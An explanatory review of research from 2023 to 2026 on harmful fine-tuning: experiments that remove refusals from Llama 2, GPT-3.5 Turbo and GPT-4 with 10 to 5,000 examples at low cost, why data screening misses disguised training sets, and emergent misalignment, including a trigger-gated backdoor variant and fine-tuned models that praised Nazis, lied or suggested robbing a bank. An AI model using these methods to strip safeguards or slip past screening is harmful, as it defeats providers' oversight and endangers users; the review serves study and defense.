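# Harmful fine-tuning of language models: how the research developed from 2023 to 2026

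## Safety training, fine-tuning and who can do it

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further, on a smaller dataset, to suit it to a particular job. It is routine, and developers also use it to teach their models to refuse some requests. Later fine-tuning can undo that. Harmful fine-tuning is further training that makes a safety-trained language model comply with requests it used to refuse. Some people do this deliberately, while others only want a better customer-service bot and weaken the refusals as a side effect.

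Systematic work on the problem began in October 2023, when several research groups reported that small fine-tuning runs removed most refusals from leading models. Researchers proposed dozens of defenses over the next three years. Outside researchers tested some of these defenses and found that most of the ones they tested failed.

### How a model comes to refuse

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its output depends on its weights (also called parameters), which are billions of numbers that training adjusts. Training happens in stages. Llama 2, a family of models from Meta with 7 to 70 billion parameters, is a useful example because its developers described the stages in detail.

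In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) used 2 trillion tokens from public sources. They excluded some sites that contained a lot of personal information but otherwise filtered little, partly so that the model could later help with tasks such as recognizing hate speech. A classifier rated about 0.2% of the documents as probably toxic. A model pretrained this way can pick up dangerous knowledge and has no particular tendency to withhold it.

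Safety training comes after pretraining, as part of turning the model into a chat assistant. Annotators first write demonstrations, each a prompt with a good answer, and the model trains on them. Touvron and colleagues collected 27,540 of these. For the safety portion, annotators wrote prompts that might draw out bad behavior, along with safe responses to them.

After a few thousand safety demonstrations, Meta's team switched to human feedback, in which annotators compare two answers from the model and pick the better one. The team used more than a million of these comparisons to train reward models, separate networks that give any answer a numerical score. It trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, since the two goals can conflict. It then trained the chat model towards high-scoring answers, partly by sampling several answers to a prompt and fine-tuning on the best,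 and partly with a reinforcement learning algorithm. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, usually with a reason and often with an offer to help with something else. When asked for a scam email requesting 10,000 dollars, an early version of the Llama 2 chat model wrote one. The final version declined and explained that such emails are unethical and potentially illegal. The model generates this kind of refusal itself, without a separate filter, because training has made refusal more probable than compliance. The tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as the model's other abilities.

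### The fine-tuning objective

Fine-tuning adjusts those weights again. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the calculation as a search for the weight change Δθ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

Σᵢ₌₁ᵐ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

- m is the number of training examples, and i counts through them.
- sᵢ is the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. uᵢ is the user's message.
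- aᵢ is the target answer, the one the model should learn to give.
- θ stands for the weights of the safety-trained model at the start, so θ + Δθ are the weights after fine-tuning.
- p(…) is the probability that the changed model gives to the target answer, once it has the system prompt and the user's message as input.

Lowering the negative logarithm of an answer's probability raises the probability. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the negative logarithm is a sum over tokens. A token to which the model gives a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6 to the sum, and one at 0.5 adds about 0.7. The largest contributions therefore come from target answers to which the model currently gives a low probability. For a safety-trained model, these include helpful replies to dangerous requests.

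The formula is the same whether or not an answer is harmful. Touvron and colleagues used the same kind of objective, computed only on the answer tokens, when they trained Llama 2 on its demonstrations, including the safe responses. The formula also has no term that preserves the model's earlier refusals. If a dataset consists entirely of arithmetic problems, for example, the sum measures how well the model does arithmetic, not whether its refusals have changed. This is why benign fine-tuning, on data with no harmful content, can still weaken them.

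The computer approaches the best Δθ gradually because no one can solve for it directly. It takes a batch of examples, works out for each weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower the sum, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. This shift of all the weights is a gradient step, and a setting called the learning rate scales its size. An epoch is one pass through the whole dataset, so 1,000 examples in batches of 50 make 20 steps per epoch.

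Doing this for every weight of a large model takes a great deal of memory, because the usual algorithms store extra running averages for each weight they train. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, found a much cheaper way. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it. For an input x, the layer now computes

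h = W₀x + BAx

The width of the thin matrices is the rank, r. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives 4,096 as a typical input and output size and 8 as a typical rank. With these values, the full matrix has about 16.8 million weights, while B and A together have 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, which is 256 times fewer. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the number of trained parameters by a factor of up to 10,000 and the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. The file that holds the result shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

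Freezing the original weights during LoRA fine-tuning doesn't protect the model's refusals, because the model runs on the sum of the frozen weights, W₀, and the trained update, BA. Removing BA restores the original model. This is useful to a company repairing its own model, but it doesn't stop someone who wanted the change.

### Open weights and hosted services

How much anyone can do about harmful fine-tuning depends on who runs the training. Anyone can download, run and retrain the parameters of an open-weight model. Whoever retrains it chooses the data, the algorithm and the number of steps, can start over as often as they like, and doesn't have to show anyone the work. The developer can shape the model before release and attach a license. Qi and colleagues suggest that licenses could require safety checks on every fine-tuned version, but concede that such terms may be hard to enforce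 against adversaries.

In hosted fine-tuning, the customer uploads example conversations, the provider trains the model on its own machines, and the customer can use the finished model over the internet but never receives its weights. When Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's service in 2023, the number of epochs was the only training setting they could control. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) bases its account of the problem on this division of work, in which the user determines the data, and the provider determines the algorithm and its settings and may filter or alter what the user uploads. The provider can also test the finished model before serving it.

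These advantages over the developer of an open-weight model come with drawbacks. Huang and colleagues point out that repeating the full safety training after every customer's job would be too expensive and might damage the skill the customer paid for. The provider also has more at stake, because the harmful answers come from its own servers. It may face legal liability for them, and a hostile customer could deliberately fine-tune a model to give harmful answers to get the provider into trouble.

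Whether fine-tuning is hosted depends on who runs the training, not on which model is trained. In 2026 Microsoft offers hosted fine-tuning of open-weight models, including Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which anyone could also download and train themselves. OpenAI is winding down its own fine-tuning service. In May 2026 it stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organizations that had never run one, and in July it cut off those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining active customers can train until January 6, 2027, according to a company notice quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*.

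### The releases of summer 2023

Both kinds of access became available for capable, safety-trained chat models within five weeks of each other. On July 18, Meta (2023) released the weights of Llama 2, in both pretrained and chat versions, free for research and commercial use. Pretraining the models had taken 3.3 million hours of processor time, but users who downloaded them did not have to pay for this, and fine-tuning took far less. On the same day, Microsoft (2023) told developers that they could fine-tune language models on their own Windows PCs if they had a good enough graphics processor.

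OpenAI followed on August 22 by letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI now lets users fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo for specific tasks* (2023). Customers could already fine-tune its older GPT-3 base models, but GPT-3.5 Turbo was a safety-trained chat model. Ars Technica's *You can now train ChatGPT on your own documents via API* (2023) explained that it was also the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. Fine-tuning it was cheap; in OpenAI's example, training on a 100,000-token file for three epochs would cost $2.40.

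Meta argued that openness made models safer because a large community could stress-test them and find problems fast. Much of the later research on harmful fine-tuning did use Llama models, which partly supports this. But openness helps more with finding flaws than with fixing them, because a corrected version only helps people who choose to download it, and older copies stay unchanged. Meta had also published the pretrained Llama 2 without safety training, so someone who wanted a model with no refusals didn't strictly need to remove them from the chat version. The chat version was a more convenient starting point because it had already been trained to follow instructions.

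The developers mostly expected their safety training to withstand difficult prompts. Touvron and colleagues had more than 350 people try to coax unsafe answers out of Llama 2, a practice known as red teaming. They measured progress by how many successful prompts one person could write in an hour, and over several rounds that number fell from 1.8 to 0.45 for the 7-billion-parameter model. They also had raters judge the models' answers to about 2,000 adversarial prompts. They thought RLHF might make the model harder to jailbreak, which means using a cleverly worded request to talk it out of its refusals. In each case the testers varied the input but not the model's weights.

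Touvron and colleagues told developers to do their own safety testing and tuning before deploying an application, explaining that Meta's tests could not cover every scenario. This advice was sensible, but it depended on developers wanting a safe product. OpenAI addressed the problem more directly by running customers' training data through two automatic moderation systems, one of them powered by GPT-4, to "preserve the default model's safety features". This precaution assumes that a moderation system can recognize the dangerous training examples as unsafe.

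In 2022, researchers had already proposed "self-destructing models" and tried to make small models resist fine-tuning for harmful tasks. The safety training of commercial chat models did not have this purpose. Qi and colleagues judged that the standard techniques were built to restrict what a model does when people use it, not to cover later fine-tuning.

### Two measures of harm

Researchers test whether fine-tuning has damaged a model's refusals by giving the model a set of harmful requests before and after fine-tuning and grading its answers. Grading methods vary, and the measures have confusingly similar names.

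Qi and colleagues wrote 330 test requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. They gave GPT-4 the policy and a grading guide and had it grade every answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). Their *harmfulness score* is the average grade, and their *harmfulness rate* is the share of answers graded 5. Before any fine-tuning, the smallest Llama 2 chat model had a harmfulness score of 1.06 and a harmfulness rate of 0.3% in one of their tests, so its safety training was working well against direct requests.

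Many later papers on defenses instead report a *harmful score*. This is the percentage of answers labeled harmful by a moderation classifier, a model trained to sort text into harmful and harmless. Huang and colleagues list other variants in their survey, including a search for set phrases in the answer.

These scales can't be converted into one another. If GPT-4 grades each of a model's ten answers 4, the harmfulness score is 4.0, which is very bad, but the harmfulness rate is zero because no answer got a 5. A classifier might flag all ten, for a harmful score of 100. A harmful score of 4, unlike a harmfulness score of 4, would be a good result for a defense, because it means the classifier flagged only 4 answers in every 100. Even results on the same measure may not be comparable if two papers use different test requests or judges. None of these scales measure how much damage an answer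 could do. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that their grades reflect inappropriate content, regardless of how realistic or serious the resulting harm would be.

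## The experiments of October to December 2023

Between October and December 2023, at least six research groups reported that a small amount of fine-tuning removes most refusals from safety-trained chat models. They used much the same method. In the basic experiment, the researchers paired harmful requests with answers that complied, fine-tuned a chat model on the pairs, and tested it on harmful requests that were not in the training data. Two of the groups also found that fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken refusals.

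### Small datasets and small budgets

Qi and colleagues distinguished three levels of risk according to the training data: explicitly harmful examples, examples designed to weaken refusals but containing nothing explicitly harmful, and ordinary datasets that a well-meaning customer might choose. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, the smallest Llama 2 chat model, on explicitly harmful examples. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten of these examples raised its harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8% and cost less than $0.20.

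The Llama model was trained on 10 examples for five epochs. With a batch size of 10, each epoch was one gradient step, so only five steps raised the model's harmfulness rate from 0.3% to 50.0%. This step count applies only to Llama, because OpenAI's customers couldn't set the batch size. Training on 50 examples raised the Llama model's rate to 80.3%, and 100 examples raised it no further.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, showed that the problem extended beyond one or two developers. They fine-tuned eight open-weight chat models from five organizations on 100 harmful examples, using the equivalent of about one hour on a single graphics processor. All eight models then complied with nearly every harmful request in the test. By their count, the safety training of the Llama 2 chat models had used about 100,000 examples, a thousand times as many. Even 50 harmful examples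 were enough to make the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model give unsafe answers to 93.0% of the test requests. Bhardwaj and Poria (2023), in *Language Model Unalignment*, got a similar result from ChatGPT with 100 examples.

Yang and colleagues' hardware limited them to models of at most 13 billion parameters. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, extended the result to the largest Llama 2 chat model, which had been the most capable open-weight model when Meta released it. Using LoRA on a single GPU, they cut its refusals to about 1% for less than $200. When they instead tried a simple jailbreak prompt on the original Llama 2 chat models, the models still refused 35% to 55% of the requests. Their dataset was much larger than the others, at about 5,000 question-and-answer pairs according to Volkov (2024) in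 *Badllama 3*. By July 2024, Volkov needed 45 minutes and less than $2.50 to remove the safety training from Llama 3 70B, and 5 minutes and less than $0.50 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, tested whether a more capable model would resist better. As part of a red-teaming project with OpenAI, they fine-tuned GPT-4, then the company's strongest model, on 340 examples. They estimated that repeating the whole process would cost less than $245, with more than half going to the labor of writing harmful requests and about $63 to training. When fine-tuned on only about 30 of the examples, GPT-4 still complied with nearly every test request, though more of its answers included words discouraging the user.

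The table sets these runs side by side. Because the tests differed, small differences between rows mean little.

| Experiment | Model | Harmful examples | Compliance before | Compliance after | Who or what judged the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 | 1.8% | 88.8% | GPT-4 |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-Chat | 10 | 0.3% | 50.0% | GPT-4 |
| Yang and colleagues | Eight models, 7 to 13 billion parameters | 100 | 0% to 25.5% | 98.0% to 99.5% | Fixed rules, then people |
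| Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2 chat, 70 billion parameters | About 5,000 | 5% | 99.4% | Phrase matching, plus a person for the fine-tuned model |
| Zhan and colleagues | GPT-4 | 340 | 6.8% | 94.9% | A person |

### Requests unlike the training data

Yang and colleagues tested whether a model would learn to comply only with requests close to those in its training data. They took all 200 of their test requests from three categories that they had left out of training: illegal activity, hate speech and malware. The high compliance rates in the table are for these categories.

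The effect also appeared in other languages. Yang and colleagues had trained only on English, but the fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter Llama model gave violating answers to 98.5% of the requests in Chinese and 92.5% in French, compared with about 19% in each language for the original model. The training data also contained only single question-and-answer pairs, but when two annotators held longer conversations with a fine-tuned model, its second answer was unsafe in 28 of 30 cases.

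A hundred examples that don't cover malware can't teach a model much about it. The model must have acquired that knowledge earlier, mostly in pretraining. Safety training had left the knowledge in place, and fine-tuning led the model to use it.

However, compliance did not spread fully to unfamiliar requests. Zhan and colleagues drew their 59 test requests from the same pool as their training examples, so their 95% success rate applies to familiar kinds of request. They also wrote 16 more complex requests, on subjects such as theft and malware, and the fine-tuned GPT-4 answered 10 of them directly. It refused the other six until the researchers led up to them over several turns of conversation, an approach that did not work on the original GPT-4. Lermen and colleagues found a smaller effect with copyright, which their training data did not cover. Their model refused about 12 of 103 copyright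 requests, compared with 5 of 783 requests on the subjects it had trained on.

### Retained abilities

Removing refusals would matter less if it also ruined the model, so the researchers ran standard ability tests before and after fine-tuning. Most scores barely changed. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Lermen and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter model went from 62% to 63%, and Zhan and colleagues' GPT-4 went from 82.0% to 81.3%. In Yang and colleagues' averages of six tests, the larger Llama model fell from 55.8 to 55.1, while a model from Shanghai AI Laboratory rose from 46.2 to 48.8.

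Qi and colleagues found larger losses on MT-Bench, which scores a chat model's answers from 1 to 10. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score fell from 8.00 to 7.46 after training on 100 harmful examples, still well above the 6.86 of the largest Llama 2 chat model. On a handful of legal tasks, the same fine-tuned model did worse on yes-or-no questions but better on free-text tasks, such as supplying a case citation.

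None of these tests measures how useful the harmful answers are. Yang and colleagues had two annotators grade answers for harm, and the annotators put 76% of them in the most severe of five grades. Counting refusals gives weaker evidence than grading harm. Lermen and colleagues published a sample answer in which the model, asked to deny the health risks of smoking, wrote a newspaper article that twice concedes smoking is a dangerous habit. The answer counts as compliance because the model didn't refuse. Volkov points out that a model can score as fully compliant while producing gibberish.

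### Grading by people and by models

Qi and colleagues used GPT-4 to grade their results, so they checked its grades against human judgment. Four of them graded 400 answers using the same rules. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when graders agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.54, which is moderate, on the full five-point scale, and 0.79 when they reduced the grades to harmful or not harmful. GPT-4 was better at separating harmful from harmless answers than at deciding how harmful an answer was. The harmfulness rate counts only answers with the top grade, so it depends partly on judging how harmful an answer is.

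Other automatic judges gave very different results. OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged only 10.3% of the answers from the GPT-3.5 Turbo model trained on 100 harmful examples, while GPT-4 gave 91.8% of them the highest harmfulness score. The classifier mainly detected toxic or explicit language, which instructions for fraud may not contain.

The wording of the test requests matters at least as much. *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2023) borrowed Qi and colleagues' grading method but used 520 public test requests and added wording to each that encouraged the model to comply. Under these conditions GPT-3.5 had a harmfulness rate of 63.7% before any fine-tuning, compared with 1.8% in Qi and colleagues' tests.

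The main finding holds despite these problems. Zhan and colleagues used a human grader who didn't know which model had written each answer, and measured a rise in harmful answers from 4 of 59 requests (6.8%) to 56 (94.9%). No plausible grading error would explain a change that large. The effects of benign fine-tuning are smaller and less certain.

### Harm from harmless data

OpenAI's screening of fine-tuning data had failed to stop Qi and colleagues' explicitly harmful examples, but a better screen could catch them. The researchers therefore wrote ten examples with nothing explicitly harmful in them, intended to make the model put obedience to the user first. Neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor the GPT-4 judge flagged any of them. After fine-tuning on these examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from 0% to 87.3%, and the Llama model's rose from 0% to as much as 72.1%. The researchers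 used the same system prompt before and after fine-tuning, so the prompt alone can't explain the change.

Those ten examples were a deliberate attack, but more surprisingly, harmfulness also rose after fine-tuning on popular datasets that nobody had designed to affect safety. One epoch of training on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers from Stanford, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8%. (The starting rate differs from the earlier 1.8% because the system prompt was different.) Dolly, a similar dataset from Databricks, raised it from 4.5% to 23.9%. The Llama model's rate rose less, from 0.3% to 16.1% with Alpaca and from 0.6% to 12.1% with Dolly. It reached 18.8% after training on LLaVA-Instruct, a dataset for teaching models to discuss images.

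For the Llama runs, Qi and colleagues used the officially recommended training settings, so a customer who follows those recommendations could still end up with a less safe model and might not notice. Qi and colleagues give the example of a company that fine-tunes a chatbot for high school students and trusts the original safety training to hold. Tests of the chatbot's schoolwork answers wouldn't reveal that it had become less safe.

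Benign fine-tuning did much less damage than fine-tuning on harmful examples. The models complied more often with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with other harmful requests. On the public set of 520 requests, which has a different mix of subjects, the Llama model complied with only 5.2% after training on Alpaca. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate on the original test fell from 31.8% after one epoch of Alpaca to 27.3% after three and 23.0% after five. Qi and colleagues suspected that the longer training had made the model worse at answering requests in general, including harmful ones.

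In December, Pelrine and colleagues repeated the benign experiment on GPT-4. They tested the models with the encouraging wording, which the original GPT-4 almost always resisted. Fine-tuning on a thousand Alpaca examples had almost no effect, moving the harmfulness rate from 0.8% to 1.3%, but 100 examples from another dataset, all with answers labeled safe, raised it to 71.2%. Another GPT-4 model that they had fine-tuned only on harmless data had a harmfulness rate of 80.8% with such wording and 3.5% without it, so it would probably have passed a safety test that didn't use the wording.

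Later researchers confirmed that benign fine-tuning can weaken safety, but found that it doesn't always. In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B complied with more harmful requests after fine-tuning on math problems, sentiment classification or code.

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, are more skeptical. They fine-tuned four newer models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on five harmless datasets and tested them with 1,840 harmful requests. On the four datasets with checkable answers, harmfulness generally rose during the first two epochs and then fell. By the last epoch, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as at the start. Of the other two, the smallest model was less safe on average and the other was safer. The models also tended to perform best on the task itself after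 the last epoch, so a customer would probably use that version.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that models trained on multiple-choice questions sometimes replied to a harmful request with a single letter, and that the automatic judge wrongly labeled many of these replies unsafe. Some of the apparent drop in safety therefore reflected an inability to answer in sentences. Benign fine-tuning can clearly weaken refusals, but whether it does depends on the model, the data, the length of training and the test.

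### Is safety training superficial?

Qi and colleagues inferred from the five-step run that current safety training makes "relatively surface-level changes to the model". Bhardwaj and Poria described the guardrails as not deeply rooted in the model's behavior. Pelrine and colleagues cited a related explanation from Jain and colleagues, in which fine-tuning puts a thin "wrapper" around a model and leaves most of the underlying model unchanged. On this account, benign fine-tuning replaces a safety-focused wrapper with a neutral one.

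The experiments measured the models' answers before and after fine-tuning, the amount of data used, and the cost. They show that refusals are cheap to remove and that the knowledge behind the harmful answers was still in the models after safety training, but they don't show how much that training had changed the weights, or where.

Training on a small number of examples can still change a model substantially. Qi and colleagues trained all of the Llama model's weights, so each of the five steps could change all of them. The first few steps also train strongly against refusals, because the fine-tuning objective gives most weight to answers to which the model assigns low probability. Fine-tuning might remove other trained habits just as quickly, in which case the speed would be better evidence about fine-tuning than about safety training.

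The ability tests give only weak support to the superficial view. Refusals disappeared while exam scores held steady, but the harmful examples targeted refusals and not exam skills. The Alpaca run is a fairer comparison because it targeted neither, and in that run GPT-3.5 Turbo lost general ability as well, falling from 8.00 to 6.68 on MT-Bench. Qi and colleagues offered two possible reasons for the loss of refusals in such runs. The model may forget its earlier training as it learns something new, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, or training it to be more helpful may work against its tendency to refuse.

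Later work has refined the question without settling it. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) cites evidence that a model may comply with a request while still representing it internally as harmful. If so, fine-tuning mainly breaks the connection between recognizing harm and refusing. This explanation is more specific than calling all of safety training superficial, and it suggests that a defense could try to protect that connection. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several competing explanations for why benign fine-tuning can weaken refusals. Some researchers point to the content of the training examples or their similarity to the safety-training data. Others argue that refusals hold within a "safe basin", a region of possible weight settings, and that training for another task can push the model out of it.

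The 2023 results also apply to the safety training methods of that time. Besides demonstrations and human feedback, Touvron and colleagues had used context distillation, in which they had the model answer with a safety instruction in its prompt, then fine-tuned it on those safer answers without the instruction. None of these methods trained the model to resist changes to its weights. Volkov showed that Llama 3 had the same weakness in 2024. These results can't show whether a model trained specifically to resist fine-tuning would also have this weakness. Many later defenses were attempts to build such a model.

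Qi and colleagues found that mixing safe examples into the training data reduced the damage but did not fully undo it. They told OpenAI about their results before publishing them. Zhan and colleagues also reported their results to OpenAI, and the company began filtering some harmful training examples. By December, Pelrine and colleagues found that their attacks on GPT-4 still worked, although OpenAI's moderation system blocked Zhan and colleagues' dataset.

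## Hosted fine-tuning and the screening of training data

The 2023 experiments removed refusals from open-weight and hosted models at similarly low cost. In 2024, much of the research on defenses turned to hosted services, because their providers can still act on the data, the training and the finished model.

The provider is also responsible for what it serves. Huang and colleagues think customers who upload harmful data by accident are more common than hostile ones, but they consider hostile customers the more serious threat to the provider because the legal consequences could shut the service down permanently.

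About 70% of the 2024 defenses listed in their survey act during or after the customer's training run, when only the party running the training can apply them. This figure probably overstates the shift, because the survey selected papers that fit the hosted setting. Checking the uploaded data is simpler than changing the training run, which requires new algorithms. OpenAI had checked uploaded data since it opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning.

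### From upload to training

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning platform, and its guide *Supervised fine-tuning* describes the process for the customers who remain. The customer writes a file with one example conversation per line, uploads it, and creates a job specifying the file and the model to train. Training takes minutes or hours. The file must contain at least 10 examples, and OpenAI recommends starting with 50. Ordinary jobs are therefore as small as the ones that removed refusals in 2023, so a provider can't treat a small dataset as suspicious.

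Screening takes place between upload and training. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes the process for GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Microsoft automatically checks the data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If any of these exceeds a set severity level, the job fails and the customer gets a message listing the categories. The customer pays nothing and can edit the data and try again. If the data passes, Microsoft trains the model and then tests it in simulated conversations. A model that gives harmful answers too often can't be deployed. Customers can't change the thresholds for either check.

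Qi and colleagues warned that screening means inspecting customers' data, which raises privacy and intellectual property concerns. Microsoft runs its checks in a private workspace for each customer and keeps only the final decision on whether the model can be deployed.

### What the classifiers miss

Qi and colleagues ran several moderation tools on the 100 harmful examples they had used to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged 21% of the harmful answers and 17% of the requests. Perspective flagged 17% of the answers, and Detoxify flagged 27%. The screening that OpenAI applied to fine-tuning jobs flagged none of the 100 examples, possibly because the company had set it more cautiously to avoid false alarms. The GPT-4 judge gave all 100 the highest harmfulness score.

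A capable language model can therefore recognize openly harmful training data much better than the older classifiers. But the test contained only harmful examples, so it doesn't measure how many harmless ones GPT-4 would have flagged. It also provides little evidence about less obvious data. The GPT-4 judge had missed all ten examples that Qi and colleagues wrote to encourage obedience.

The older tools missed some harms partly because their categories were too narrow. *BeaverTails* (2023), which introduced a large dataset of questions and answers labeled for safety, found that OpenAI's tool, which had narrower categories than the dataset, identified no harm in several of the dataset's categories, including terrorism and organized crime, and privacy violations. Microsoft's four categories have a similar gap, since they do not include fraud or malware.

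By December 2023 OpenAI's screening had improved, at least for its strongest model. Pelrine and colleagues tried to fine-tune GPT-4 on sets of 10 and 100 harmful examples, and the filter rejected both, though they could still fine-tune GPT-3.5 on the same sets. The filter accepted every harmless dataset for GPT-4, but in the worst case fine-tuning on one of these raised the model's harmfulness score from 1.07 to 4.6 out of 5.

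That score depends on the encouraging wording in the test requests. Still, a more accurate filter wouldn't have prevented the rise, because the examples contained nothing harmful.

Pelrine and colleagues also got past the filter with a mostly harmless dataset in which fewer than 1% of the examples made false or slanted claims about one politician. GPT-4 fine-tuned on this dataset gave hostile answers to neutral questions about her. They point out that this much contamination could arise by accident if a company trains on its users' conversations.

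### A worked example

Huang and colleagues measured the errors of a moderation classifier from the BeaverTails project. It missed 7.71% of harmful examples and wrongly flagged 3.64% of harmless ones. If a provider removes every flagged example and trains on the rest, then:

- of 1,000 harmful examples, about 77 pass and 923 are caught;
- of 10,000 harmless examples, about 364 are lost.

In the experiments of 2023, 10 to 100 harmful examples were enough to remove most refusals, so 77 could be enough to do the same. The comparison is rough because the 2023 datasets consisted entirely of harmful examples, whereas the 77 might be scattered among thousands of harmless ones. The examples that a classifier misses may also be milder or vaguer than the ones it catches, and teach the model less.

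The error rates depend heavily on the data. *Legilimens* (2024) reports eight tests in which the BeaverTails classifier missed between 8% and 71% of harmful items, and OpenAI's moderation tool missed between 1% and 87%. A miss rate of 7.71% is therefore close to the best case for the BeaverTails classifier. If it missed 71%, 710 of the 1,000 harmful examples would pass.

The provider could refuse the whole job if the classifier flags even one example. This would stop nearly all openly harmful datasets, but it would stop honest customers too. With a false alarm rate of 3.64%, a harmless dataset of 100 examples has a more than 97% chance of at least one flag, assuming the errors are independent. To keep these customers, the provider has to tolerate some flagged content, which is presumably why Microsoft sets a minimum severity.

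All of these figures are for undisguised training data. Researchers have since built data that passes screening and still makes models comply with harmful requests, as Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) confirmed in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported a different kind of damage, which screening for harmful content is also poorly suited to prevent. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for insecure code, and the answers didn't mention the flaws.

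The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make money quickly. The model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recall in *Conditional misalignment*. It gave troubling answers to about 20% of non-coding questions, according to Kowatek's *Researchers puzzled by AI that praises Nazis after training on insecure code*. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment. It differs from the loss of refusals because the model can give a harmful answer to an innocent question.

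The most informative control used nearly the same code but changed the requests, so that the user asked for insecure code for a security course. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the broad misbehavior largely disappeared after training on this version. The flawed code alone therefore can't explain the effect, which seems to depend on the assistant giving the code to someone who doesn't know about the flaw. This makes data screening harder, because the two datasets would look almost identical to a classifier that checks only the answers.

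The misbehavior can also be hidden. The talk *Emergent Misalignment* describes a variant in which the model learned to write insecure code only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. Its broader misbehavior also appeared only with the trigger.

#### Replications and rates

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced and extended this finding in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, with correct and incorrect answers to each. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the incorrect answers in any of these fields caused broad misalignment, while fine-tuning on the correct answers did not. A model trained on bad advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong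 ones, and are presumably also harder to spot in a dataset.

The team repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and training it on the incorrect answers had much the same effect. Emergent misalignment therefore can't simply result from undoing safety training.

But most of this evidence comes from data that the researchers generated to be wrong throughout. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on data written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

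The rates also vary between models and tests. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and found that misaligned behavior rose by 13.4 percentage points on a general alignment test and by 23.1 points on a test of deception. It then tested open-weight models with 4 to 671 billion parameters, training each twice, and counted the effect as consistent only if it was significant both times. Models that were better aligned at the start tended to deteriorate more, perhaps partly because a badly aligned model has less room to get worse. The paper also cites earlier work that found no emergent misalignment in one 32-billion-parameter model trained on insecure code.

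#### Explanations

The leading explanation is that a model learns many characters in pretraining, including malicious ones, and that narrow training on bad answers makes it act more like one of these. To look for evidence, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to break GPT-4o's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text, into components that people can try to interpret. One component, which they named the "toxic persona", became more active after fine-tuning on bad data. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

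These interventions are stronger evidence than a correlation because researchers changed the component and observed the effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports a similar experiment during training. It identified a small set of activation directions that existed before fine-tuning and were common to four unrelated kinds of bad data. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised its rate to as much as 45.4%.

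In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that the original model matters. They could use its activations on a test question before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned the answer would be afterwards.

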